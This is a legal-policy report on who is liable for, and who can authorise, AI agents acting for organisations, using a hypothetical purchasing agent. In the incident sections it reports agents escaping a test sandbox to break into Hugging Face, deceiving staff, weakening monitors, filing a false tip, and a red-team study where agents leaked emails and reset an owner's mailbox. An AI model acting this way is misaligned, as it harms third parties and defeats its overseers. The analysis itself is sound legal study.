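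Agents create a further difficulty, because an organisation can hold information that none of its employees has. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, said that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that companies therefore often use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If Halden's monitoring system flags the ten orders and nobody opens the alert, combining what the employees know will not show that Halden knew about the orders. A court could still find that Halden ought to have known, which is easier to establish, but only where the law accepts this in place of actual knowledge.

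The United Kingdom moved away from the directing mind test for some crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 26 December 2023, an organisation is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how it is run. This can include people well below the board, and might include a regional director. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending the same rule to all criminal offences.

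Both versions still require a manager to commit the offence, including its mental element, before it becomes the organisation's offence too. If Halden's AI agent sends a bank false invoices that no one asked for or saw, no manager has committed an offence that could be attributed to Halden. The 2023 Act's separate offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies to large organisations. It does not require a guilty manager, but it does require fraud by an employee, an agent or some other associated person. An AI agent is not a person, so on an ordinary reading its false invoices would not meet that requirement.

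In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that these failures all occur because the software that does the prohibited act has no guilty mind, and its independence hides the intentions of the people behind it. They propose that courts treat the system's pursuit of a goal as evidence of those people's intent, its ability to predict results as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of whether they met the standard of care. They do not want to make AI a legal person.

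Safety design is the most convincing of the proposed grounds for finding fault, because people chose the design and a court can compare it with what others do. Using an agent's persistence as a stand-in for human intent is more doubtful. An agent may pursue a goal by a route that its developer and its user would both have refused, and its persistence is then evidence about the agent but little evidence about anyone else. A court that treated it as proof of human intent would be punishing people for a purpose they did not have.

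### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for a state of mind behind software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system after a change of passwords, and the exchange lost most of its normal price information. B2C2's program then used a price that Boonen had set for times when it had too little data. Two other traders' accounts were short of funds, and the exchange automatically sold their bitcoin at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, another cryptocurrency, at roughly 250 times the market rate.

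Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was mistake. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was fundamentally mistaken about a term and the other party knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges held that, where deterministic programs make a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract is formed. They asked whether Boonen had known or believed that his price could only be accepted by mistake, and whether he had been trying to take advantage of that. He had not, so the defence failed and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

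The approach made sense for B2C2's program because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and Boonen had chosen the disputed price himself. The trial judge, whose approach the majority largely followed, left open how the law should deal with computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

An agent built on a language model differs from B2C2's program in the respects that mattered to the court. Nobody wrote a rule telling Halden's agent to place ten orders of €4,900. The model produced that plan while working, from its training, the buyer's request and the limits in its settings. The agent also has no single programmer. One company trained the model, another may have built the purchasing product, an engineer at Halden set the limits, and the buyer typed the request. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so his knowledge was plausibly B2C2's, but a software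 supplier's engineers do not work for Halden and have probably never heard of its rule against splitting.

*Quoine* remains useful where a person foresaw the result. Suppose the Halden engineer expected purchases of around €50,000 and set a limit of €5,000 per order so that the agent would split them and nobody senior would review them. The engineer's knowledge then explains the orders much as Boonen's explained the price, and Halden could hardly claim that the orders were unexpected.

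The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, offered an approach that suits agents better. He asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and their circumstances, and thought such a trader would at once have seen a fundamental mistake. This test does not depend on who wrote the program or when, so it would also work where a supplier's own software accepts Halden's ten orders. Under the majority's test, the supplier probably knew nothing, because whoever programmed its order system had no idea what Halden would send. Lord Mance's approach would let a court ask whether a reasonable salesperson who saw the ten orders, and had received Halden's purchasing rules, would have realised that something was wrong.

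The drawback of Lord Mance's approach is that it treats a party as having knowledge it never had. That is acceptable when a court is deciding whether to undo a bargain, since the worst outcome is that the party loses a windfall. It would be much harder to justify convicting someone of fraud on that basis.

### Duties owed by the organisation itself

A different response is to examine the organisation's conduct rather than anyone's state of mind. Petrin argues for this in *Corporate Accountability for AI* (June 2026), a summary of two papers. Corporate liability has traditionally relied on human acts, knowledge or intentions that the law can attribute to the company. He thinks attribution becomes harder when harm arises from the interaction of agents, people and procedures, with no individual clearly at fault. He would place duties directly on the organisation and judge it by a collective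 standard of care. He prefers this approach to strict liability, and he rejects legal personhood for AI.

Petrin supports this with early court decisions about AI. He finds that courts have focused on what the organisation did and avoided asking whether the AI system misbehaved. The Air Canada decision fits his description, because the tribunal found the airline careless without naming a careless employee. Petrin concludes that the remaining gaps are probably narrow and that lawmakers can fill them one at a time.

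That conclusion is persuasive for negligence. If Halden gave an agent a company account and no limit on total spending, a court can call this careless without asking what anyone at Halden was thinking. It is less persuasive for offences that require knowledge or dishonesty, because a collective standard of care cannot show that a company meant to deceive anyone. To cover such cases, Petrin's approach would need lawmakers to create new offences, as the UK did with failure to prevent fraud.

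He also expects the change to reach directors and officers. He suggests that their personal contribution to decisions may eventually matter less, and that the law may judge them solely by the organisational systems and safeguards they put in place. Until then, he argues, court decisions on a company's liability to outsiders should inform its directors' duties, and a lost lawsuit over AI should put a board on notice.

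Strict liability is the main alternative to Petrin's approach to compensating victims. A person whose account an agent empties usually cannot see the agent's settings, its logs or the company's internal warnings, and strict liability does not require them to prove that any of these were inadequate. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care can run a million agents without having to compensate the victims of the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes the firm pay for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to run fewer agents or to keep them away from dangerous tasks.

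The case against strict liability is strongest where harm is hard to define. A car that hits a wall causes damage everyone recognises, but an agent can disappoint people in many ways, for example by negotiating too hard or giving advice that turns out badly. Making the deployer pay for all of this would go far beyond the rule for human employees, where the employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong. Strict liability would be easier to defend for a short list of harms, such as physical injury and damage to other people's computer systems.

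Some American lawmakers want to apply product liability, a limited form of strict liability, to AI. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would class AI systems as products so that injured people could sue the companies responsible, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. But a claimant generally has to show a defect, and when the alleged defect is in the design, this often means arguing about whether a safer design was available, which brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable care.

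Neither approach satisfies people who think that serious wrongdoing requires a culpable human. An organisation can compensate victims from its funds, but punishment is supposed to express blame, and Mukherjee and Chang note the long debate over whether fines can adequately punish an entity that cannot go to prison. They also warn that the law may blame whichever human is closest to the harm, regardless of how much control that person had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

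An organisation can also try to meet a duty to have good systems with documents alone. *Tesco* shows the risk, since the company escaped conviction partly because it had a proper system of supervision, even though that system had failed in the shop. Halden could adopt a policy that no agent may split purchases and train its staff in it every year, yet never build a check into the agent. If a court accepts the policy as reasonable care, Halden gains a defence with little effort, and its suppliers and customers are no safer.

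A court can guard against this by asking for evidence that a safeguard worked in practice. Halden could show how often the check had stopped an order, who had reviewed the alerts and what happened after the last failure. Published standards help too, because the organisation did not write them. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when developers train or test advanced agents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these include limiting the tools and networks that agents can access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. The agencies wrote the practices for AI developers, so a court could use them to judge a developer, but they would be a weak guide to what a pump manufacturer should do.

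### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, is a hard case for all these rules. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI company OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping a supposedly isolated test environment. The news outlet Semafor reported that the models were being tested on their hacking ability and were trying to get the answer sheets. METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

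Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes OpenAI as calling the break-in "the most severe activity of this kind" it had found from its models. OpenAI said a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible, and attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". On this account, no employee chose Hugging Face as a target. The table applies each rule to the incident, leaving aside which country's law would govern it.

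| Rule | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Likely result on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | A director or top officer intended the break-in | Fails |
| Purpose of the statute (*Meridian*) | Whoever ran the tests had the knowledge that the statute requires | Fails for intent; possible where "ought to have known" is enough |
| Pooled knowledge (*Bank of New England*) | Employees together knew enough | May show knowledge of the risk, but no intention to enter Hugging Face |
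| UK senior-manager rule | A senior manager committed the offence | Fails |
| Programmer's knowledge (*Quoine*) | The developers foresaw this result | Doubtful, since nobody programmed the attack |
| Organisation's own duty of care (Petrin) | The safeguards fell below a reasonable standard | A serious claim |
| Strict liability | The agents caused the loss | Succeeds |

The rules that require intent fail because OpenAI's staff wanted the models to solve the test by legitimate means. The US federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has the same difficulty. It prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright points out that such intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point to the senators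 at the September hearing, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud statute and unfair competition law, arguing that a company cannot escape the consequences of unsafe conduct by saying that an AI did it. The state's Assembly Bill 316 may stop OpenAI from using that defence, but where an offence requires knowing access, the nonprofit still has to show who had that knowledge.

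A negligence claim looks much stronger. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it could foresee that one might hack something it should not, even if it could not foresee which company. The dispute would be over precautions, where OpenAI could point to the isolated environment and Hugging Face could answer that hundreds of agents had got out of it. In a letter to OpenAI, Hawley called both the test and the company's reported failure to act when it discovered the incident "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

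If employees knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and did nothing, the claimant could rely on what those employees knew during that period. In the nonprofit's lawsuit, OpenAI has pointed to the technical report it published, the fact that it slowed development, and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards. A court deciding on negligence would be more interested in the measures meant to keep the agents inside the test environment.

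Each new incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and had weakened its monitoring systems. The AI company Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia and avoided a fee for public data on a state website. After these reports, a developer that lets an agent act freely on the internet will struggle to argue that trouble was unforeseeable.

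### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill aimed at the gap in hacking law. *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a report by the government technology news site MeriTalk, sets out its main provisions. The AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA offence.

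As MeriTalk describes it, the operator provision requires the agent to have acted recklessly. A reckless person sees a risk and takes it anyway, and courts have no settled way of deciding whether software has done that. The word "knowingly" can also be read in more than one way. Suppose Halden's agent cannot open a supplier's price list and breaks into the supplier's system to get it. Halden knew that it was running the agent, and if "knowingly" requires only that, nearly every operator meets the requirement. Under the stricter test that 葉 describes, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, and Halden almost certainly did not know that.

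Hawley's own explanation avoids the problem. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The recklessness then lies in a human decision, such as giving an agent broad access after it has broken into something. Courts know how to judge such decisions, and the bill would be clearer if its operator provision followed Hawley's wording.

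The developer provision resembles Petrin's idea of a duty owed by the organisation, because it depends on safeguards and on what the developer had reason to know. It would be easy to prove that OpenAI knew the models could hack, since it was testing for that ability, and a trial would centre on whether the isolation was reasonable. The provision could not support a prosecution over the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It would also make what is essentially negligence a crime, which is a severe step when nobody agrees yet on what safeguards for agents are reasonable.

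Hawley has described broader aims. According to Krishnan, he said at the September hearing that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been reckless. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison, but the provisions MeriTalk describes apply to operators and developers.

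The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley and Murphy would then have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026) mentions it, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, as a proposal that would let people sue over hacking by agents. The firm expects the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity, but considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House.

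## Who inside the organisation can authorise an agent

A court can hold Halden to its agent's ten orders, or find the company careless for allowing them, without identifying anyone who had the power to permit them. Halden itself still needs to know who had that power. Its directors will want to know whether an employee exceeded their powers, and its auditors whether the purchase ever had a valid approval. To find out, they have to trace how authority was delegated through the company, starting from its source.

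### From the statute to the agent

A company gets its powers from the statute it is formed under and from its own constitution, and both normally give those powers to the board. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. In Britain, *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* provide a standard constitution for companies that do not write their own. Article 3 lets the directors exercise all the company's powers. Article 5 lets them delegate those powers to a person or committee on any terms they choose, and revoke the delegation. The person or committee may delegate the powers further only if the directors have said so.

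An AI agent is neither a person nor a committee, so a board cannot delegate to one under these articles. The board can give a power to an employee, who then uses software to exercise it. Unless the directors run the agent themselves, they have to delegate the power to a person, whose post is then the authorising role.

It is less clear whether the employee delegates her power further when she lets an agent use it. If she does, she needs the directors' permission. If the agent counts as a tool, she delegates nothing, just as a clerk delegates nothing to a calculator. But an agent can make choices that a calculator can't, such as which supplier to use. A board can settle the question by stating which managers may let agents use their powers, and for what.

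Few boards spell out every power they delegate. Walker Morris' *Directors’ actual and apparent authority to bind company*, a law firm's note on an English case, explains that a board can also delegate by implication. A managing director, for example, may do whatever usually falls within that office, even without a formal appointment. By the same reasoning, a head of procurement can probably choose the department's ordering software. It is harder to say whether she can also let that software commit the company to purchases unsupervised, because companies have not used such agents long enough to establish what is usual.

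FAR's *1.602-1 Authority*, part of the US government's purchasing rules, lets contracting officers bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. They must receive the limits of that authority in writing, and the public must be able to find out what those limits are. By contrast, under section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, someone who deals with a British company in good faith may assume that its constitution does not limit the directors' power to bind it or to authorise others to do so.

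Under the rule of attenuation, nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Without it, a buyer could get around her own spending limit by starting an agent with a higher one.

To authorise an agent, a person must hold the power to grant authority, which can differ from the power to act. A hospital's medical director may appoint a surgeon to perform operations that the director could not perform. A finance director may appoint the clerk who releases payments, even if the company's rules forbid the director to release any. Halden's board could likewise let its head of IT authorise purchasing agents without letting her buy anything herself, but it would have to state that she has this power.

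The same limit applies to the first principal in the chain. A town council cannot authorise an agent to collect a tax that no statute allows the council to levy. The principal must also perform some acts itself. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's.

### Five roles behind one "user"

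The word "user" often covers the holder of the authorising role, the agent owner, the invoker and the approver. It can also cover the administrator, who creates the agent's accounts and connects it to tools and data. At Halden these could be five different people.

| Role | At Halden | What the role does not include |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the authorising role | Head of procurement, up to €50,000 | Knowledge of how the agent works |
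| Agent owner | Operations manager who set its purpose and limits | Power to buy anything, unless the post has it |
| Invoker | Buyer who starts it on a task | Power to spend more than €5,000 |
| Approver | Whoever receives a request to confirm an order | Power to approve, unless the post has it |
| Administrator | IT engineer who opens its account | Any say in what Halden buys |

Products and papers use these words in conflicting ways. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for managing the identities of a company's agents, each agent must have a "sponsor", who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. It can also have an "owner", who looks after its configuration and credentials. Microsoft's sponsor is close to what this report calls the agent owner, while its owner is closer to the administrator.

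The compulsory sponsor can still be weak evidence of who has authority. The sponsor can be a group, and if someone creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, the service may automatically make that person the sponsor. Sponsors justify access requests and decide on renewals, but none of this shows that they are allowed to spend the company's money.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents digital identities, separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice both owns a trading agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. But in an investment firm, the employee who owns a trading agent may have no power to trade.

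Some organisations may want to combine the two roles. An opinion article in the technology news outlet ITWeb recommends a named business owner with the authority to approve an agent's purpose, boundaries and acceptable risks. That works well when an agent stays within one department. But an agent that handles complaints and also pays refunds needs authority from both customer service and finance, and a single owner with authority over both may be a director who doesn't have time for the job.

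### Access is not authority

An administrator who opens an account for an agent makes it able to act, but usually gives it no authority, because the administrator has no authority over purchases, salaries or contracts to pass on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the technical protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. These protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

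In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own access to do something the person asking isn't allowed to do. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer to run, could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save output under the name of a billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no permission to change.

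The access settings worked as designed, and the compiler was allowed to write to the directory for its own purposes. The problem was that the user had relied on the compiler's access for a purpose nobody had approved. An AI agent is more vulnerable to this kind of misuse than a compiler because it takes requests in ordinary language from many people and may have access to several systems at once.

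The organisation's records can also be wrong about who holds authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company sets up an agent to approve discounts according to the permissions in its software. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks the permission, but the person whose judgement the company relies on has no formal authority in the system either. The agent follows the permissions it was set up with and cannot detect that they differ from how the company works in practice.

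If the directors have long known and accepted that a certain person decides on discounts, that person may hold the power by implication, even if this conflicts with the software's settings. The company has to settle who holds the power before it configures an agent, because an agent, unlike a human clerk, would not know whom to ask.

### The two-limit rule

An agent that acts for an organisation has no authority of its own, so it must be exercising that of a person or role inside the organisation. It can therefore do no more than the holder of that authority may do. The organisation may also have given the agent a narrower job than the holder's, and the agent cannot go beyond that job either. Call the actions that the agent's own grant covers *G*, and the actions that the authority it is exercising covers *P*. The agent may do only what lies in both:

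permitted actions = *G* ∩ *P*

Suppose a hospital lets a pharmacy agent order any medicine on an approved list, which includes painkillers and sedatives. A ward nurse who may order painkillers and bandages, but not sedatives, uses the agent. It may order painkillers for her, but not sedatives, because she may not order them, or bandages, because they are not on its list.

Common business software already applies a technical version of this rule. According to Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*, a program acting for a signed-in user has only the permissions granted to both the program and the user, so it can never have more privileges than the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two limits at the level of the organisation. A user may ask for something that the organisation's policy prohibits,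 and the organisation may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

The software checks permissions, but a company's spending limits often exist only in a policy document. If nobody has entered the nurse's limits in the ordering system, the overlap the software calculates will be wider than the overlap of real authority.

Another weakness is that the formula tests one action at a time, so ten orders can each pass while together breaking a limit. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on combined actions as one of the two main remaining gaps. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system, sold by their company ChainIT, that reserves part of a budget before each payment so that two simultaneous payments cannot use the same money. This protects a fixed total, but it would not detect a purchase split into several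 orders that stay within that total, because someone has to judge whether the orders meet the same need.

### The buyer's €5,000

Halden's purchasing agent serves the whole procurement department, so the IT engineer gave its account access to far more than €49,000. That access did not determine what the agent was authorised to spend. The head of procurement had given the agent the task of buying machine parts in orders of up to €5,000. On the day of the ten orders, a buyer started the agent, so it was acting under the buyer's authority, which was also limited to €5,000 and subject to the ban on splitting orders.

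Whether that authority covered the ten orders depends on whether they were one purchase, as it would in a dispute with the supplier. If the orders met ten unrelated needs that happened to fall due together, the buyer had authority for all of them. If they met a single need, the buyer did not, because the buyer's €5,000 authority was conditional on not splitting purchases. Only the head of procurement, or someone above her, could then have authorised the purchase, whatever the engineer's account settings allowed.

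If the head of procurement had started the agent herself and asked for the same parts, the purchase would have fallen within her €50,000 limit, and splitting it into ten orders would not have avoided any limit on her. She would only have had to widen the agent's grant or accept that its orders had to stay small. An eleventh order of €4,900 would have exceeded her authority by taking the total to €53,900. The same agent placing the same orders from the same account can therefore act with or without authority, depending on who started it.

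### Shared agents and departed creators

The rule gives a clear answer only when it is clear whose authority the agent is exercising, which is often hard to tell. Suppose a trainee with no power to buy anything asks the department's agent for a €3,000 drill. The head of procurement holds the authorising role for the agent because she gave it its job, but for this purchase the agent would be exercising the trainee's authority, and the trainee has none. The agent should refuse or ask someone who can approve the drill.

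An agent can make a purchase for a trainee who lacks the authority to make it, but only if the head of procurement has given the agent its own power to do so. She could let it buy stationery up to €200, for example, and the trainee's request would then merely prompt the agent to use that power. A storekeeper can similarly hand out gloves to a trainee who could not have bought them, because the storekeeper has a standing power to do so and uses judgement about who needs them. Without such a power, treating every request as the department's because the agent belongs to the department would give the trainee the powers of its head. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, warns against treating user access and agent access as interchangeable.

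When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody makes a request, so it can be unclear who is behind its actions. Suppose an engineer at Halden set up an agent that reorders lubricant every Monday, then resigned in March, and the orders continue. Blackburn and colleagues treat a scheduled workflow as acting for the organisation that controls it. This fits the law of agency, since Halden was the principal all along and still exists. The agent can keep acting for Halden after the engineer leaves, just as employees keep their jobs when the manager who hired them leaves. The authorising role belongs to whoever now holds the post with power over warehouse supplies.

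If the engineer had simply lent the agent his own account and spending limit, the agent's authority ended with his job. In the terms of the formula, *P* is then empty and the agent may do nothing. So Halden has to find out whether someone with the necessary power granted the agent authority in the company's name. Bucci and Lu recommend checking authority when an action takes place, because a grant that was valid at the start may since have lapsed. A Monday order in April would fail such a check if the agent was still relying on the engineer's authority.

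Appointing a new owner for an agent does not give the agent authority it lacked. When an agent's sponsor leaves, Microsoft's service automatically transfers the agent to the sponsor's manager, according to *Manage agent identities in your organization*. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this happens without notice unless the company has set up notifications. The manager may become accountable for an agent she has never heard of, and may not have the authority to make the purchases it makes.

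### Forbidden requests and empty approvals

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show her everyone's salaries. She does not have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does, because it does administrative work there. If it shows her the salaries, it is a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks that access. The head of personnel can authorise the release of salary data, but has not authorised this disclosure.

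An agent can properly give an employee information from a database that the employee cannot open, provided the personnel department has decided what the agent may release and to whom. For example, a company may want its agent to tell any employee the pay range for an advertised job. The agent then exercises the personnel department's authority to release that information, and the employee's own access is irrelevant. But giving the agent access to the database and inviting all staff to use it does not show that the department has approved the release of every salary the agent can find.

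An approval does not authorise an agent if the person who gives it lacks the power to do so. Suppose Halden's agent tries to buy a motor for €12,000 and its software sends the request to a shift supervisor, who has no authority over purchases but clicks "approve". The click records his agreement, but he cannot give the agent a power he does not have. That power still belongs to the head of procurement.

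The supervisor can reasonably answer that Halden gave him the power to decide the request by choosing to send it to him. Whether he is right depends on who at Halden made that choice. If the head of procurement had decided that supervisors should approve motors up to €15,000, and her own terms allowed her to delegate, he had the authority. An engineer who picked his name from a list while building the approval form could not have given him that authority.

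A supplier's protection against unauthorised commitments depends on the kind of customer. Under *Subpart 301.6—Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities*, a rule of the US health department, the government is not bound by commitments from people without delegated contracting authority. An employee who makes one faces discipline, and a contractor who relies on it does so at its own risk, since the government may be unable to ratify it afterwards. Halden's supplier is safer because it can often rely on apparent authority, and it would have no reason to know who had clicked.

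### Sub-agents and mergers

Many AI agents can start other agents and hand them part of a task. The American Law Institute allows a human agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent has actual or apparent authority to do so, and the British model articles have a similar rule for further delegation. Applied to software, this means that the person who let the first agent start others also authorises those subagents, and the first agent cannot authorise them itself. If nobody gave that permission, the subagents have no authority, even if the first agent stayed within its own limits.

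*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent delegating a task must pass on only the permissions the task needs. The sub-agent's grant becomes a third limit in the formula. For example, an agent that may read a company's sales figures and write to its customers should give a chart-drawing sub-agent permission only to read the figures.

A sub-agent can be treated as part of the same program if it runs inside the same system, under the same limits, and exists only for the task. The question of who authorised it arises when it has its own account, keeps its own records or belongs to another firm. In an example from an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a separate agent for a summary, and the second agent ends up working with customer records that no policy had allowed it to see.

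An agent can relay a request that it lacks the power to carry out itself, without breaking the rule that nobody can pass on more power than they hold. In an example from the same article, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, and it is limited by its own grant and the payer's authority. This arrangement is safer than giving all three the power to pay, provided that the banking agent can confirm that the request came from the payer.

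If a larger manufacturer absorbs Halden in a merger, the principal itself ceases to exist. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's actual authority ends when a principal that is not an individual ceases to exist, unless the law provides otherwise. Merger statutes commonly transfer the old company's contracts and debts to the new one, so the larger manufacturer would owe whatever Halden owed for the ten orders. Its board would also become the source of authority. The head of procurement would keep her authorising role only if that board kept her post and her €50,000 limit, or let them continue in practice.

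It is reasonable to think that the agent's authority passes to the merged company with everything else, since otherwise a factory would have to stop ordering parts on the day of the merger. Some statutes may well have this effect. Even then, only the existing grants would carry over, and from then on the new board could alter them but Halden's former directors could not. If the buyer had instead bought Halden's shares and kept the company in existence, Halden's chain of authority would have continued until someone changed it.

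In either case, the new management has to act to end any grants of authority it does not want. A human agent's authority ends when she has notice that the principal has revoked it. Notifying an AI agent is not enough, so the company has to close the agent's account or change its settings. The company should also tell suppliers, because the agent's apparent authority lasts for as long as they can reasonably believe that it still acts for the company.

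### Owners and strangers in *Agents of Chaos*

The most detailed experiment on agents that take instructions from several people did not settle who was responsible for them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual computers, email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner who set it up, controlled its environment and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

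The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting it, so with her agreement it reset its own email setup, which cut off its access to the mailbox. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to repair the setup by hand. The agents refused some requests, including one to alter stored emails and one to forge a sender's address.

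Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to others. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. The researchers ask whether the fault for the deleted email setup lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the firm that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced under current designs. They leave open whether it should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation.

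The study was a search for weaknesses, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The agent software was at an early stage, some agents could run any command on their machines, and developers have since released stronger models. The study also provides little evidence about organisations, because its "owner" combines the agent owner, the administrator and the holder of the authorising role, and the laboratory never appears as a principal with limits of its own.

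In the email case, authority is easier to determine than blame. Under the two-limit rule, nobody authorised the reset. The researcher, who invoked the agent, had no authority over the owner's email. The owner had that authority and had given the agent access to the mailbox, but had not asked for or agreed to a reset.

By putting the agent where others could instruct it, the owner had arguably agreed to let it serve them. That agreement could cover a colleague's request for a greeting or a meeting, but hardly the removal of the owner's own email setup. In a company, the colleague's request would come with a job title, and the agent would need a way to check whether that job gave the colleague authority to make the request.

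## How a delegation chain shows that an organisation stands at its start

Like an agent that takes a request from a colleague, Halden's supplier needs to check what the sender of an order is allowed to do. But the supplier can't look in Halden's staff directory or read the board's resolutions. It has only the order and any credentials that came with it. Engineers designed most such credentials for a person who lets an app use an account, so they work well for showing that a certain program acts for a certain user. It is harder to show that the program acts for a company, and that someone with the power to commit the company deployed it.

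### What an access token contains

An access token is a digital pass that a program presents when it asks another system to do something. Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. For example, a user who wants a travel app to read her calendar logs in to the calendar service and approves the request. The service then issues the app a token that works only for the calendar, so she doesn't have to give the app her password. Halden's login service could likewise issue its purchasing agent a token for the supplier's ordering system, if the supplier had agreed to accept Halden's tokens.

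Many tokens are lists of labelled statements that the issuer signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed the list and that nobody has changed it since.

| Field | Meaning | Example at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The system that issued and signed the token | Halden's login service |
| sub (subject) | Whom the token is about, usually the user whose rights it carries | The buyer |
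| act (actor) | Who is using those rights for the subject | The purchasing agent |
| client_id | The registered program that asked for the token | The purchasing software |
| aud (audience) | The system that should accept the token | The supplier's ordering system |
| scope | What the token allows | Placing orders |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working | Five minutes after issue |

The signature proves who made these statements, but not that they are true. If an administrator at Halden has entered the wrong person as a buyer, the token will contain the mistake and the signature will still be valid.

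### Delegation and impersonation

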